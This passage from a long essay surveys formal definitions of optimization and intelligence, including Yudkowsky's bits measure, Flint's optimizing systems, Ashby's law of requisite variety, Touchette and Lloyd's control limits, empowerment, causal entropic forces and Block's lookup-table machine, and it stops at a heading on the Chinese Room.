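The intentional stance also works on a thermostat, which we can describe as wanting the room at 20 °C and believing that it is at 18. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a test of whether such a description adds anything. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of those cases and nothing else. When we say that the animal wants food, we group together events that a physiologist would have to explain separately. A simple thermostat fails the test because one mechanical explanation covers every time it closes the switch.

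### How small a target the system hit

Yudkowsky turned the idea into a number in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The calculation needs a list of possible outcomes and the order in which the system prefers them:

optimization power = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one reached).

Suppose a courier has to leave a parcel in the one correct locker out of 1,024. If the parcel ends up there, the score is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a smaller example, where a system achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the score is log₂ (8/2), or 2 bits. Each extra bit means the system hit a target half the size. If some outcomes would be more likely than others without the system, the calculation uses their probabilities instead of counting them equally.

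The score measures how surprising the result would be if nothing had been steering towards it. But any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so one could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit that mind with 30 bits. Yudkowsky rules this out by requiring that the supposed goal make the whole description shorter. Stating the goal "to produce this sequence" takes as much space as listing the flips, so it explains nothing.

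The number doesn't measure whether the result would have survived a disturbance. Suppose one courier reads the numbers on the lockers, while another has memorised "walk forty paces, turn left, open the third door". Both find the correct locker and score 10 bits. If someone moves the front entrance by a few metres, the first courier still finds the correct locker, but the second goes to the wrong one. A third courier who picks a locker at random also has one chance in 1,024 of scoring 10 bits. Repeated trials, which Yudkowsky allows for, would show that the third courier was lucky, but they would not distinguish the first two unless something changed between trials.

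The heater has the same problem. Suppose the room, without heating, would be equally likely to be at any of the 11 whole-degree temperatures from 15 to 25 °C. Three of these are within a degree of 20, so a heater that gets the room into that band scores log₂(11 ÷ 3), or about 1.9 bits. On a mild night, it scores 1.9 bits whether it could also have coped with −10 °C outside or would have failed at 5 °C.

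Yudkowsky does bring in disturbances when he explains why anyone would talk about optimization. If a coin always lands heads, we can say so without adding that it wants to. Talking about optimization becomes useful when interference can make a system's next steps hard to predict but the final outcome stays predictable. Interference therefore helps us decide whether the concept applies, but the formula does not include it.

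### Systems that get back on track

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, called the *basin of attraction*, even when something disturbs it on the way.

Flint's system includes both whatever does the work and whatever the work changes. In one example, builders, food, materials and a blueprint are sealed inside a chamber. Left alone, the chamber tends to end up with a house in it. If someone sneaks in at night and knocks down a wall, the builders rebuild it the next day. But if a disturbance killed the builders, the chamber would no longer tend towards containing a house.

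Most physical systems don't recover like this. If someone moves one ball while several are bouncing around a billiard table, all the balls will probably come to rest in different places than they would have otherwise. A satellite that gets a small push settles into a new orbit and doesn't tend to return to the old one.

Flint's simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate, x = 1, and adjusts it to minimize (x² − 2)². At each step, it calculates the slope of that function, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of the slope from x. The first slope is −4, so the estimate rises to 1.004. The next is about −3.98, so it rises to about 1.008, and the steps continue until the estimate is very close to 1.41421.

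While the program is running, someone can overwrite the estimate with a different number, and the program will usually recover. Changing a variable in the middle of a run would make most software crash or give a wrong answer. Flint describes the basin as every number that the variable can hold, but the code as printed has a smaller one:

| Someone changes the estimate to | Next estimate | Final result |
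|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.54 | √2 |
| −3 | −2.916 | −√2 |
| 0 | 0 | Stops at 0, where the slope is zero |
| 30 | −77.76 | Swings ever more widely until the program crashes |

The estimate returns to √2 from anything between just above 0 and about 15.9. If someone changes it to −3, it goes to −√2 instead, which makes the function just as small but is not what the user asked for. Whether this counts as recovering depends on whether the target set includes −√2. The program also recovers only from changes to the estimate. If someone changes the step size from a thousandth to 1, the estimate goes from 1 to 5 and then to −455.

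Mathematicians call such a target set an *attractor*, and Flint acknowledges that the definition is very close to theirs. A later review below Flint's essay argues that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still in its basin will move towards its target. That is true after a single disturbance, but if someone reset the estimate to 5 every second step, it would stay in the basin without ever reaching √2. In practice, reaching the target depends on how fast a system recovers compared with how often something disturbs it.

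A comment on the essay raises a harder case: a program can also solve such a problem in one step, by working out algebraically where the slope is zero. It finds the same answer, but it doesn't obviously fit Flint's definition because there is no gradual approach to disturb. This would be a serious omission in a definition of problem-solving. It matters less for reach, because one can still ask how many different problems the program would solve correctly.

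### The ball, the robot and the bottle cap

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system too. Its basin is the whole valley and its target is the lowest point. The ball will still roll to the bottom if someone moves or pushes it, but not if they carve it into a cube or build a wall across the slope.

If a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom is added, it lifts the ball over the wall when the ball gets stuck. The ball then reaches the bottom under many more conditions. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree, with the ball alone near the weak end and the ball with the robot further up. Yudkowsky's formula would give both systems the same score if the ball reached the bottom in both cases.

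The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it, or reverse a sign in its code so that it carries the ball to the highest point instead. Almost no change that small would stop a ball without a robot from rolling downhill. Flint still calls the system with the robot more robust, which is reasonable if walls are more common than memory faults, but that judgment requires deciding which disturbances matter.

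Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, proposed the bottle cap as a test case for such definitions. A cap keeps water in a bottle. There are far fewer ways to arrange water molecules inside the bottle than inside and outside it, so a definition that looks only at how unlikely the result is may count the cap as an optimizer. Flint's definition excludes it. The capped bottle starts and ends with all the water inside, and a molecule placed outside does not go back in, so the system's target set is no smaller than its basin.

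Another comment imagines a cap that lets molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, stray molecules would eventually hit the cap and get trapped, so this bottle would be an optimizing system. The cap would need a source of power, because otherwise it would break the second law of thermodynamics. When the bottle is full, an observer can tell this cap from an ordinary one only by taking some water out.

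### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint proposes three ways to compare optimizing systems.

*Robustness* is how many ways, and how much, someone can disturb a system without stopping it from hitting its target. A self-driving car may still get to its destination if someone moves it to another street, but not if they scramble the memory that holds its code. Of the three, robustness is the most similar to reach.

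It may be tempting to replace robustness with a single ratio, the size of the basin divided by the size of the target set. The heater shows why this fails. It has 682 possible states, of which 186 are in the target set, a ratio of about 3.7. A cooling unit that works up to 35 °C adds 15 outdoor temperatures. That makes the basin about half as large again, but it does the same to the target set, because the room can be at 20 °C on each of those hotter days too. The ratio stays at 3.7 even though the system now copes with much more. The range of outdoor temperatures has to appear separately, as it does in Flint's version. (An observer can also make a basin look larger just by counting more variables.)

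*Duality* is the extent to which the part of a system that optimizes can be separated from the part it optimizes. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic. A tree is not, because the roots, leaves and trunk that do the growing are also what grows. Its DNA can't be singled out as the optimizer, because every cell has a copy and a strand of DNA can do nothing without the cell around it.

In Filan's other awkward case, a person is trying to earn money. Without a liver the person would die and earn nothing, which raises the question of whether the liver is optimizing for income. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver is the optimizer makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting". This avoids a silly conclusion but makes the definition less useful for measuring intelligence, because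 people usually want to know how intelligent the person is, apart from the economy, and Flint's definition gives a result only for the two together.

*Retargetability* is how easily a tiny change can give a system a different target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory sends the vase to another shelf. A ball in a valley can't be retargeted this way, because changing where it ends up means reshaping the ground. Flint puts trees in between, since growing leaves of another shape would require the same genetic change in every cell. Planarian flatworms are easier to retarget than trees, since rewriting their electrical pattern is enough. The heater is the easiest, since anyone can turn the dial.

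### From optimization to intelligence

Flint defines only optimization, not intelligence, and Yudkowsky says in the comments on his essay that he does not equate intelligence with a number of bits in some arbitrary field. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Efficient" means achieving a lot with few resources, which is close to Chis-Ciure and Levin's search efficiency. "Cross-domain" means doing so in many kinds of situation. For example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

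Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, connected Flint's definition to intelligence in a comment on the essay. In Shah's version, a *task* is an environment together with a target set. Something solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target. How well it performs depends on how robust the system is and how fast the system reaches the target. The generality of its intelligence depends on how many tasks it can solve, how diverse they are, and how well it performs on them. Flint liked the proposal and added that something should have to solve each task in a reasonably broad range of environments.

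Adding a ball to a valley produces an optimizing system for only one outcome, a ball at the bottom. The ball therefore has almost no generality, which fits the fact that nobody calls it intelligent.

A tree is a better test because it is very robust. It grows towards its full size in many soils and climates, and some trees can grow back after being cut down at the base of the trunk. Flint thought in 2020 that no machine could gather and use resources so flexibly, or recover from so much damage. The intentional stance works on plants too. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* points out that one can predict a plant's behaviour by supposing that it wants as much light as possible and believes that turning its leaves towards the source will get it. But all of this serves the same outcome, a full-grown tree. A tree cannot move a vase or build a dam, so on Shah's account it has little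 generality despite its robustness.

The tree shows that reaching one outcome from many conditions is a different kind of breadth from being able to bring about many different outcomes. Robustness measures the first kind, as does Djordjevic's adaptive reach, which averages over environments after someone has chosen the goal. Intelligence in the ordinary sense seems to need both. Retargetability links them, because a system that cannot take on a new target can only solve tasks that share its old one.

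Strength within one field doesn't make up for a lack of breadth. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, was extremely good at reaching winning positions and could do nothing else. Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, suggests in *Domain-limited optimization* that optimization can be arbitrarily strong and still affect only a small part of the state space. The group hopes this would allow people to build very powerful systems that are also safe. In *Defining optimization*, it accepts that anything with an attractor is an optimizer, but calls the simplest cases "boring". It also says that researchers have no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, though they tend to feel they know one when they see it.

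Shah's proposal is weak because it gives no way to measure how diverse tasks are. If each position counts as a separate task, a robot that can put a vase at any of a million positions solves a million tasks, yet it is less intelligent than a person who can cook, drive and teach. One could count all tasks that need the same method as one task, including the million vase positions. But an observer would then have to look inside the system to see how it solves its tasks, which Flint's definition did not require.

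The review of Flint's essay argues that the definition should also require learning, meaning that an agent can steer towards a goal in a class of worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without that requirement, bacteria that spread an infection and a climate that warms itself would count along with dangerous AI systems, even though they pose very different problems.

Flint's framework can partly accommodate this. Putting a robot in an unfamiliar valley is another way to disturb the system, and a robot that learns its way around will recover more often than one that relies on a stored map. Learning would then widen the basin. But a robot with stored maps of every valley in the test would have an equally wide basin without learning anything, and the two robots would perform differently only in a valley that the makers of the second had not thought of.

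## Measuring sensing and control in bits

A robot with a map of every valley still has to sense which valley it is in and be able to act differently depending on the result. Information theory sets limits on both. It uses one unit, the bit, to measure what a system senses, what it can do and how uncertain the outcome remains, so we can ask how much sensing a given amount of control requires.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

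The psychiatrist Ross Ashby set out one of the earliest of these limits in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, his 1956 book on control in animals and machines. It can be derived from a small table. Suppose eight kinds of weather would leave an unheated room at 13, 14, 15 and so on up to 20 °C. The heater always gets a correct forecast, and it can either stay off or add 4 degrees.

| Weather | Room with heater off | Room with heater on | Response | Result |
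|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 °C | 17 °C | On | 17 °C |
| 2 | 14 °C | 18 °C | On | 18 °C |
| 3 | 15 °C | 19 °C | On | 19 °C |
| 4 | 16 °C | 20 °C | On | 20 °C |
| 5 | 17 °C | 21 °C | Off | 17 °C |
| 6 | 18 °C | 22 °C | Off | 18 °C |
| 7 | 19 °C | 23 °C | Off | 19 °C |
| 8 | 20 °C | 24 °C | Off | 20 °C |

Eight kinds of weather now lead to four room temperatures, and no other plan for using the heater can produce fewer. With the heater off, each kind of weather gives a different temperature, and the same is true with the heater on. Any one temperature can therefore result from at most two kinds of weather, one with the heater off and one with it on, so eight kinds of weather must produce at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 temperatures.

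*Ashby Ch 11*, an online guide to the relevant chapter, gives the general rule. With r disturbances and c responses, at least r/c outcomes remain. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

Here V, the "variety", is log₂ of the number of possible outcomes, disturbances or responses. The disturbances have 3 bits of variety and the heater's responses have 1, so at least 2 bits remain in the outcome. The Cybernetics Society quotes Ashby's summary of this limit, "only variety can destroy variety". To hold the room at exactly one temperature, the heater would need eight responses.

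The law depends only on the number of outcomes, not on how far apart they are. If the heater added 1 degree instead of 4, it could still reduce the eight temperatures to four, but these would be 14, 16, 18 and 20 °C. The room would then vary over 6 degrees instead of 3, even though the variety would be the same.

The derivation also assumes that, for a given response, different disturbances always produce different outcomes. Thick walls can break this assumption by making two kinds of weather feel the same indoors. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this buffering and subtracts a term, K, from the right-hand side. If the walls merged the eight kinds of weather into four pairs, K would be 1 bit, and the heater might be able to limit the room to two temperatures. Principia Cybernetica gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements,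 yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's law of requisite variety "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as a general truth may make designers miss other ways to control a system. The criticism is fair. Ashby's inequality is a theorem, so no experiment can refute it, but an engineer can check whether a particular system meets its assumption. If it doesn't, the engineer may save money by buying insulation instead of a more complicated heater.

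### What changes when the sensor is imperfect

Counting treats rare weather like common weather, and it assumes that the heater always knows what is coming. Entropy removes both restrictions. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and O the outcome. Under Ashby's assumption,

H(O) ≥ H(O | R) ≥ H(D | R) = H(D) − I(D; R).

The first step holds because learning the response cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the outcome. The second step uses the assumption that, once the response is fixed, each kind of weather produces a different room temperature. The temperature is therefore at least as uncertain as the weather, given the response. The last step follows from the definition of mutual information. Because I(D; R) cannot exceed H(R), the result implies the entropy version of Ashby's law, H(O) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

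If all eight kinds of weather are equally likely and the heater responds as in the table, its response carries 1 bit about the weather, and 2 bits of uncertainty about the room's temperature remain. If a broken sensor instead switches the heater on and off at random, the heater's two responses carry no information about the weather, so at least 3 bits must remain. In fact 3.5 bits remain, because the room can now be anywhere from 13 to 24 °C. Having many possible responses therefore doesn't help unless they depend on what is happening.

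### Touchette and Lloyd's limit on control

Some actions work without any sensing. A reset button returns a machine to the same state whatever state it was in. Ashby's assumption excludes such actions, but the limit that Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved includes them:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

X is the state of the thing to be controlled, and C is the controller's setting. ΔH_closed is the reduction in uncertainty about X when the controller can sense it, and ΔH_open is the largest reduction any action can achieve without sensing. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem, calls the two kinds of controller "sighted" and "blind". Each bit a sighted controller gathers lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than a blind one could.

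Suppose a light is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either leave it alone or flip it. If the controller can't see the light, flipping it doesn't reduce the uncertainty, because the light is still equally likely to be on or off. A controller that sees the light can make sure it ends up off by flipping it only when it is on, so one bit of sensing removes one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong 11% of the time, it provides only about half a bit, and the light ends up on 11% of the time, which leaves about half a bit of uncertainty. If the controller instead has a button that always turns the light off, it can remove the whole bit without seeing the light.

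Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explain why ΔH_open has to be the maximum over every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four trays, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Lever A moves a ball from tray 2 to tray 1 and leaves the other trays alone. Lever B moves a ball from tray 3 or 4 to tray 1, from tray 1 to tray 3, and from tray 2 to tray 4. Pulling either lever without knowing where the ball is leaves 1.5 bits, a reduction of half a bit. A controller that first learns whether the ball is in the first two trays or the last two gains 1 bit of information. It can then pull A in the first case and B in the second, which always puts the ball in tray 1. This removes all 2 bits of uncertainty, more than the 1.5 bits we get by adding the half-bit reduction to the 1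 bit of information.

This does not break the limit, because lever A removes a full bit once the controller knows from the reading that the ball is in tray 1 or 2. The proof likewise treats the controller as acting blindly after a reading. The controller can reduce the remaining uncertainty, H(X | C), by at most ΔH_open, so at least H(X | C) − ΔH_open remains at the end. Subtracting this from the starting entropy H(X) gives the limit.

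A controller can also waste information from its sensor. Suppose a room's temperature varies with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the thermometer's errors have the same spread, and both follow a bell curve. The thermometer supplies half a bit of information, but a controller that corrects the full deviation it reads will still leave the room varying by 2 °C, because it replaces the room's variation with the thermometer's. If it corrects only half of each deviation, the spread falls to about 1.4 °C, a reduction of exactly half a bit. Touchette and Lloyd derive the best fraction to correct from the relative size of the variation and the noise.

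The limit matters most when uncertainty grows by itself. If small errors double at every step, a controller must gather at least one new bit per step just to keep its uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated this with the logistic map, a short equation whose value jumps chaotically at some settings. Their controller made small adjustments whenever the value came close to 0.7355 and kept it near there from step 50 to step 150. The value began jumping again as soon as they switched the controller off.

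All three parts of reach appear in the inequality. I(X; C) measures what the system takes into account, how it can affect the world depends on its actions, and the result is more predictable when less entropy remains. A system with a thousand actions and no sensor can do no better than its single best action. The sensing need not be an explicit model, which is a separate question that Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem addresses.

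Entropy doesn't measure whether the result is the right one. A controller that always turns the light off removes 1 bit of entropy even if its owner wanted the light on. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that limiting entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to a broad class of cost functions. Such a function can penalize a room at 30 °C more than one at 21 °C, but the penalties have to come from a goal.

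### Empowerment

The limit describes what happens when a controller pursues one result. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how many different results an agent could bring about and then notice. It treats the agent's actions as messages to its own future sensors:

empowerment = max I(A; S), over every way of choosing the actions A.

S is what the agent senses afterwards. Empowerment is a *channel capacity*, the engineering term for the most information that a noisy line can carry reliably. An agent's empowerment is therefore the most bits it could reliably write into the world and read back.

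If four actions always lead to four different results, empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the four lead to the same result, only three results remain, and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits.

Noise reduces it further. A two-way switch that always works gives 1 bit. If it goes the wrong way 11% of the time, the uncertainty about the result of each press is

−0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.5 bits,

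so empowerment is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. At a 50% failure rate the switch gives nothing. But a switch that *always* goes the wrong way gives 1 bit again, because an agent that knows this can simply press the opposite side.

In the third case, an agent on an open grid can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. In five steps it has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of moves, but many end in the same place. It can reach only the 1 + 4 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 61 squares within five moves. If it senses its position, its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. In the corner of a large walled grid it could reach only 21 squares, which gives 4.4 bits.

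*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes how Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment over five steps for every square in a 10 × 10 maze. The values ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares). Squares with high empowerment also tended to be closer, on average, to the rest of the maze, so looking five steps ahead gave some information about the whole maze. This depends on the maze being much the same throughout, since the agent cannot take into account a door six steps away.

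Another experiment put a box in the middle of an open grid and varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense it:

- *An agent that could push the box but not sense it* had the same empowerment everywhere, as if there were no box.
- *An agent that could do both* had more empowerment near the box, because two routes to the same square could leave the box in different places.
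- *An agent that could not push the box* had less empowerment near it, because the box was in the way. Sensing the box made no difference.

Empowerment therefore requires both sensing and acting, and it falls when the results of actions become unreliable, so it is one of the closest formal counterparts of reach. It also measures the variety of possible outcomes, which robustness leaves out, but it does not measure robustness. For example, an agent with 5.9 bits of empowerment on a dry floor could lose all of them when the floor gets wet.

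An agent can have so much power that empowerment no longer helps it decide where to go. Given 100 steps on a small open grid, it can reach every square from every other square, so all the squares have the same empowerment. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the all-powerful gods who had to take on limited forms to deal meaningfully with people. Someone has to choose how many steps to look ahead, just as someone had to choose the time horizon for a fox's goal.

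The basic measure also does not account for energy use. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes dividing empowerment by the energy it takes. It adds a second ratio, the bits a system learns about its environment per joule, so that recognition and control get separate scores. Both ratios are relative to a benchmark, and comparing two systems makes sense only if the time span, noise level and rules for counting energy are the same.

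### The control a system could have, believes it has and can exercise

An agent that doesn't know its switch is reversed won't be able to use the full bit of control it provides. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of empowerment. *Objective* empowerment is the control the agent could have in principle, calculated from the true effects of its actions. *Subjective* empowerment is the control it believes it has, calculated from the effects it expects. *True* empowerment is the control it can actually exercise.

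The last of these can differ from the others because of false beliefs or because the agent's own preferences rule out some actions. Wilson and colleagues illustrate the effect of preferences with an example from Polani. A footballer with the ball could send it almost anywhere, but in front of an open goal, a player who wants to score has only one real option.

The simulation put an agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm, chosen at random, had cheese at the end, and the other had an electric shock. A cue in a third place showed which arm had the cheese. The agent could go left, go right or visit the cue, but once it entered either arm, it stayed there for good.

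At the start, the agent's empowerment was 1 bit. Going left and going right had the same expected result, a 50% chance of cheese and a 50% chance of a shock, so the agent effectively had two actions instead of three. If it went straight into an arm, its empowerment fell to 0, because nothing it did afterwards made any difference. If it visited the cue first, all three actions had distinct results and its empowerment rose to log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. The agent had the same options in the maze before and after it saw the cue, but what it learned from the cue increased the number of results it could bring about on purpose.

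This example illustrates how sensing increases control, but it does not test the three-way distinction. Wilson and colleagues gave the agent true beliefs about its actions, which made subjective and objective empowerment equal, and they have no working definition of true empowerment to compute. They also consider what happens if preferences count. An agent that likes cheese will always visit the cue and then go to the cheese, so its "actual" empowerment is always 0, even though it solves the maze perfectly.

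They also use the three scores to mark low, intermediate and high agency. That seems a mistake, because the scores depend at least as much on the agent's situation as on its abilities. The same agent gets all three scores, depending on where it is and what it has just seen.

### Influence that does not help anyone achieve a goal

Several researchers have proposed AI assistants that keep people's empowerment high, partly because such an assistant would not need to know what each person wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this approach can go badly wrong.

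In their example, a person has one of four goals and three steps to achieve it. A robot can turn on either a panel that works towards the goals or a board of seven switches unrelated to them. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the panel, the person can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none, which gives only 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits.

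A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will choose the board, and the person will achieve nothing, although the panel would let them achieve any of the four goals with certainty. Adding more switches or steps can make the robot's preference for the board arbitrarily strong.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider a quantity between influence and success, which they call goal revelation. This is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. They prove that the quantities always come in this order:

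floor set by success ≤ goal revelation ≤ information the person's actions actually carry ≤ empowerment.

The floor on a person's empowerment, measured in bits, rises with their chances of achieving each of the possible goals. People who can achieve whatever they want must therefore have a lot of empowerment, but a lot of empowerment doesn't guarantee that ability.

Goal revelation also fails as a substitute. Suppose each of two buttons achieves its own goal 90% of the time and otherwise achieves neither. If someone secretly swaps the wiring and the person keeps pressing the same buttons, an observer can still learn 0.9 bits about the person's goal, but the person's success rate drops from 90% to 0.

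In 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, the three measures tended to rise and fall together. Averaged over the states, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. But the same state had the most empowerment and the most goal revelation in only 57.8% of environments, and the same state ranked highest on goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. This was a favourable test, because every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had swapped the buttons.

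A definition of intelligence cannot replace goals with bits of influence, because channel capacity counts all bits equally, whether they determine if a patient lives or which way a speck of dust falls. Supplying the list of goals fixes this, but the result then depends on the list, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept. Their proofs also assume that everyone can see the complete state of the world.

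### Causal entropic forces

The boldest claim of this kind came from Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). They suggested that intelligent behaviour might arise from a physical process that keeps as many futures open as possible. Their formula is

F = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ).

S_c is the entropy of the paths a system could follow from its present state X over the next τ seconds. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which this entropy increases fastest, and T_c sets the strength of the force F. A system under this force moves towards states with more varied possible futures.

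Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated several systems without giving any of them a specific task. A particle in a box moved to the middle, where it had room to go in every direction. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole upright and kept it balanced, a position from which the pole can easily move into many others. In another simulation, a disk used a smaller disk to free a third from a tube. In the last, two disks worked together to pull a string, which brought another disk within reach.

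It is remarkable that one formula produced all of this, but the force was built into the simulation, and ordinary matter does not behave this way. A gas molecule does not drift to the middle of its container because more futures are available there. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made this objection in the *New Yorker* soon after the paper appeared. To follow the force, a real system would need a mechanism that works out its possible futures and acts on the result, which is the ability the theory set out to explain.

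Salge and colleagues are more sympathetic to the proposal. They see it as a possible physical forerunner of empowerment, if someone can derive from basic thermodynamics the principle that systems produce entropy as fast as possible. As of 2013, attempts to do so had failed.

The physicist Hilbert Kappen raised a mathematical problem. If random noise is equally strong everywhere and time advances in steps, the entropy of the possible paths is the same from every starting point. For example, ten steps that each add 1 bit of randomness add 10 bits wherever the system begins. The entropy then doesn't increase in any direction, so the force is zero.

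Path entropy also counts futures that the system does not control. Suppose a visitor can leave one room by any of four doors, while in another room a machine sends the visitor out through one of eight doors at random. The second room has the higher path entropy, at 3 bits against 2. But the visitor's empowerment is 2 bits in the first room and 0 in the second, because empowerment subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Reach requires a predictable result, so on this point empowerment is the better measure.

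### Whether keeping options open is intelligence

Salge and colleagues point out that most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no particular bottle in mind. Being healthy, rich or free similarly leaves a person better prepared for whatever comes up. Salge and colleagues hypothesize that evolution gave animals a general preference for such states because it could not prepare them separately for every situation. Systems using empowerment have also solved some practical problems, such as balancing a pole, without a specified task. Salge and colleagues say that none of this is conclusive yet.

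All of this fits the view that having options often helps a system reach other goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a proof by Alexander Turner and others that the best strategies for a wide range of goals tend to involve acquiring power. If so, a system that is good at achieving its goals will often keep its options open, whatever those goals are. Open options are therefore a useful sign of intelligence, but they are valuable because of what the system can do with them later.

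Using an option to achieve a goal can reduce an agent's empowerment. The agent in the T-maze does best by eating the cheese, but eating it reduces its empowerment from 1.585 bits to 0. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a system that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal if achieving it leaves few options.

Another problem with treating objective empowerment as intelligence is that it takes the maximum over every possible way of acting, so it assumes that the agent makes the best use of its position. Kasparov and a beginner playing from the same chess position have the same legal moves, and therefore the same objective empowerment, although only Kasparov knows which moves win. Subjective empowerment depends on what the player knows, but it would not explain why Kasparov plays the winning move, since checkmate ends the game and leaves him with no moves.

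## The case for defining intelligence by what happens inside the system

A measure based on results can tell Kasparov from a beginner because they usually get different results when they play on from the same position. Defenders of a mechanism definition have a harder case in mind, in which two systems give the same results in every situation and differ only in how they produce them. If one of the two could still be unintelligent, then intelligence must depend on more than reach.

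### Block's lookup-table machine

The philosopher Ned Block described such a system in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He was arguing against the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Judges can be gullible, so Block first replaced the test with a stricter standard, under which a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.

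Two people typing for an hour could produce only a finite number of conversations, because there is a limit to how many letters anyone can type in that time. In a thought experiment, a huge team of programmers picks out all the conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly and stores them in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

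The machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, but it only searches a list. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man called Jones, who looks like a genius at chess until someone finds out that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

Block extends the argument from conversation to everything a person does. Eyes and ears can distinguish only so much detail, so a robot could face only a finite number of sequences of sights and sounds in a given time. Programmers could in principle store a response to each. Anyone who measured this robot's reach from its behaviour would have to give it the same score as a person.

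### How large the table would be

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimated the size of such a table. Suppose the judge may type up to 85 words at a time, mostly from a list of the 10,000 most common ones. Using only that list, there are 10,000⁸⁵, or 10³⁴⁰, ways to fill the 85 places. Once he allows for punctuation and a few invented words, McDermott's rough estimate is 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks. An hour has time for about 50 exchanges, which gives

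(10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰ = 10¹⁸³⁵⁰

possible conversations. (McDermott prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, apparently a slip in the multiplication.) The observable universe contains only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit of volume far smaller than an atom. Even the replies to the judge's first remark would not fit.

Block's own estimate is smaller, at 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, but he agrees that this is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. A definition of intelligence is a claim about what intelligence is, so one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it.

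The size of the table is therefore a practical objection. It shows that nobody is likely to meet Block's machine, and that any real system that talks sensibly for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. This matters more to people who follow Carnap and choose definitions for their usefulness, since a case that never occurs does little to reduce it. Block anticipated this response and answered that nobody had given any reason to think a purely behavioural definition would be useful to science. Supporters of reach need to supply such a reason.

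One could exclude the table by adding a condition, for example that the system's storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block points out that this condition is about what goes on inside the system, so anyone who adds it has already accepted his conclusion.

McDermott's main reply, which doesn't depend on the size of Block's table, starts with a hypothetical program that models a human mind well enough to count as intelligent. Programmers often make software faster by working out answers in advance and storing them. If they did this automatically and without limit, they could turn the program into Block's table without a team of writers inventing the replies. McDermott argues that if we credit the original program with thoughts, we should credit the optimised version with them too.

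This is an answer in principle, because under it the table could exist and would not be obviously unintelligent. But optimisation guarantees only the same outputs. The same method would turn a program that multiplies into a printed multiplication table, and few people would say the printed table multiplies.

### The Chinese Room

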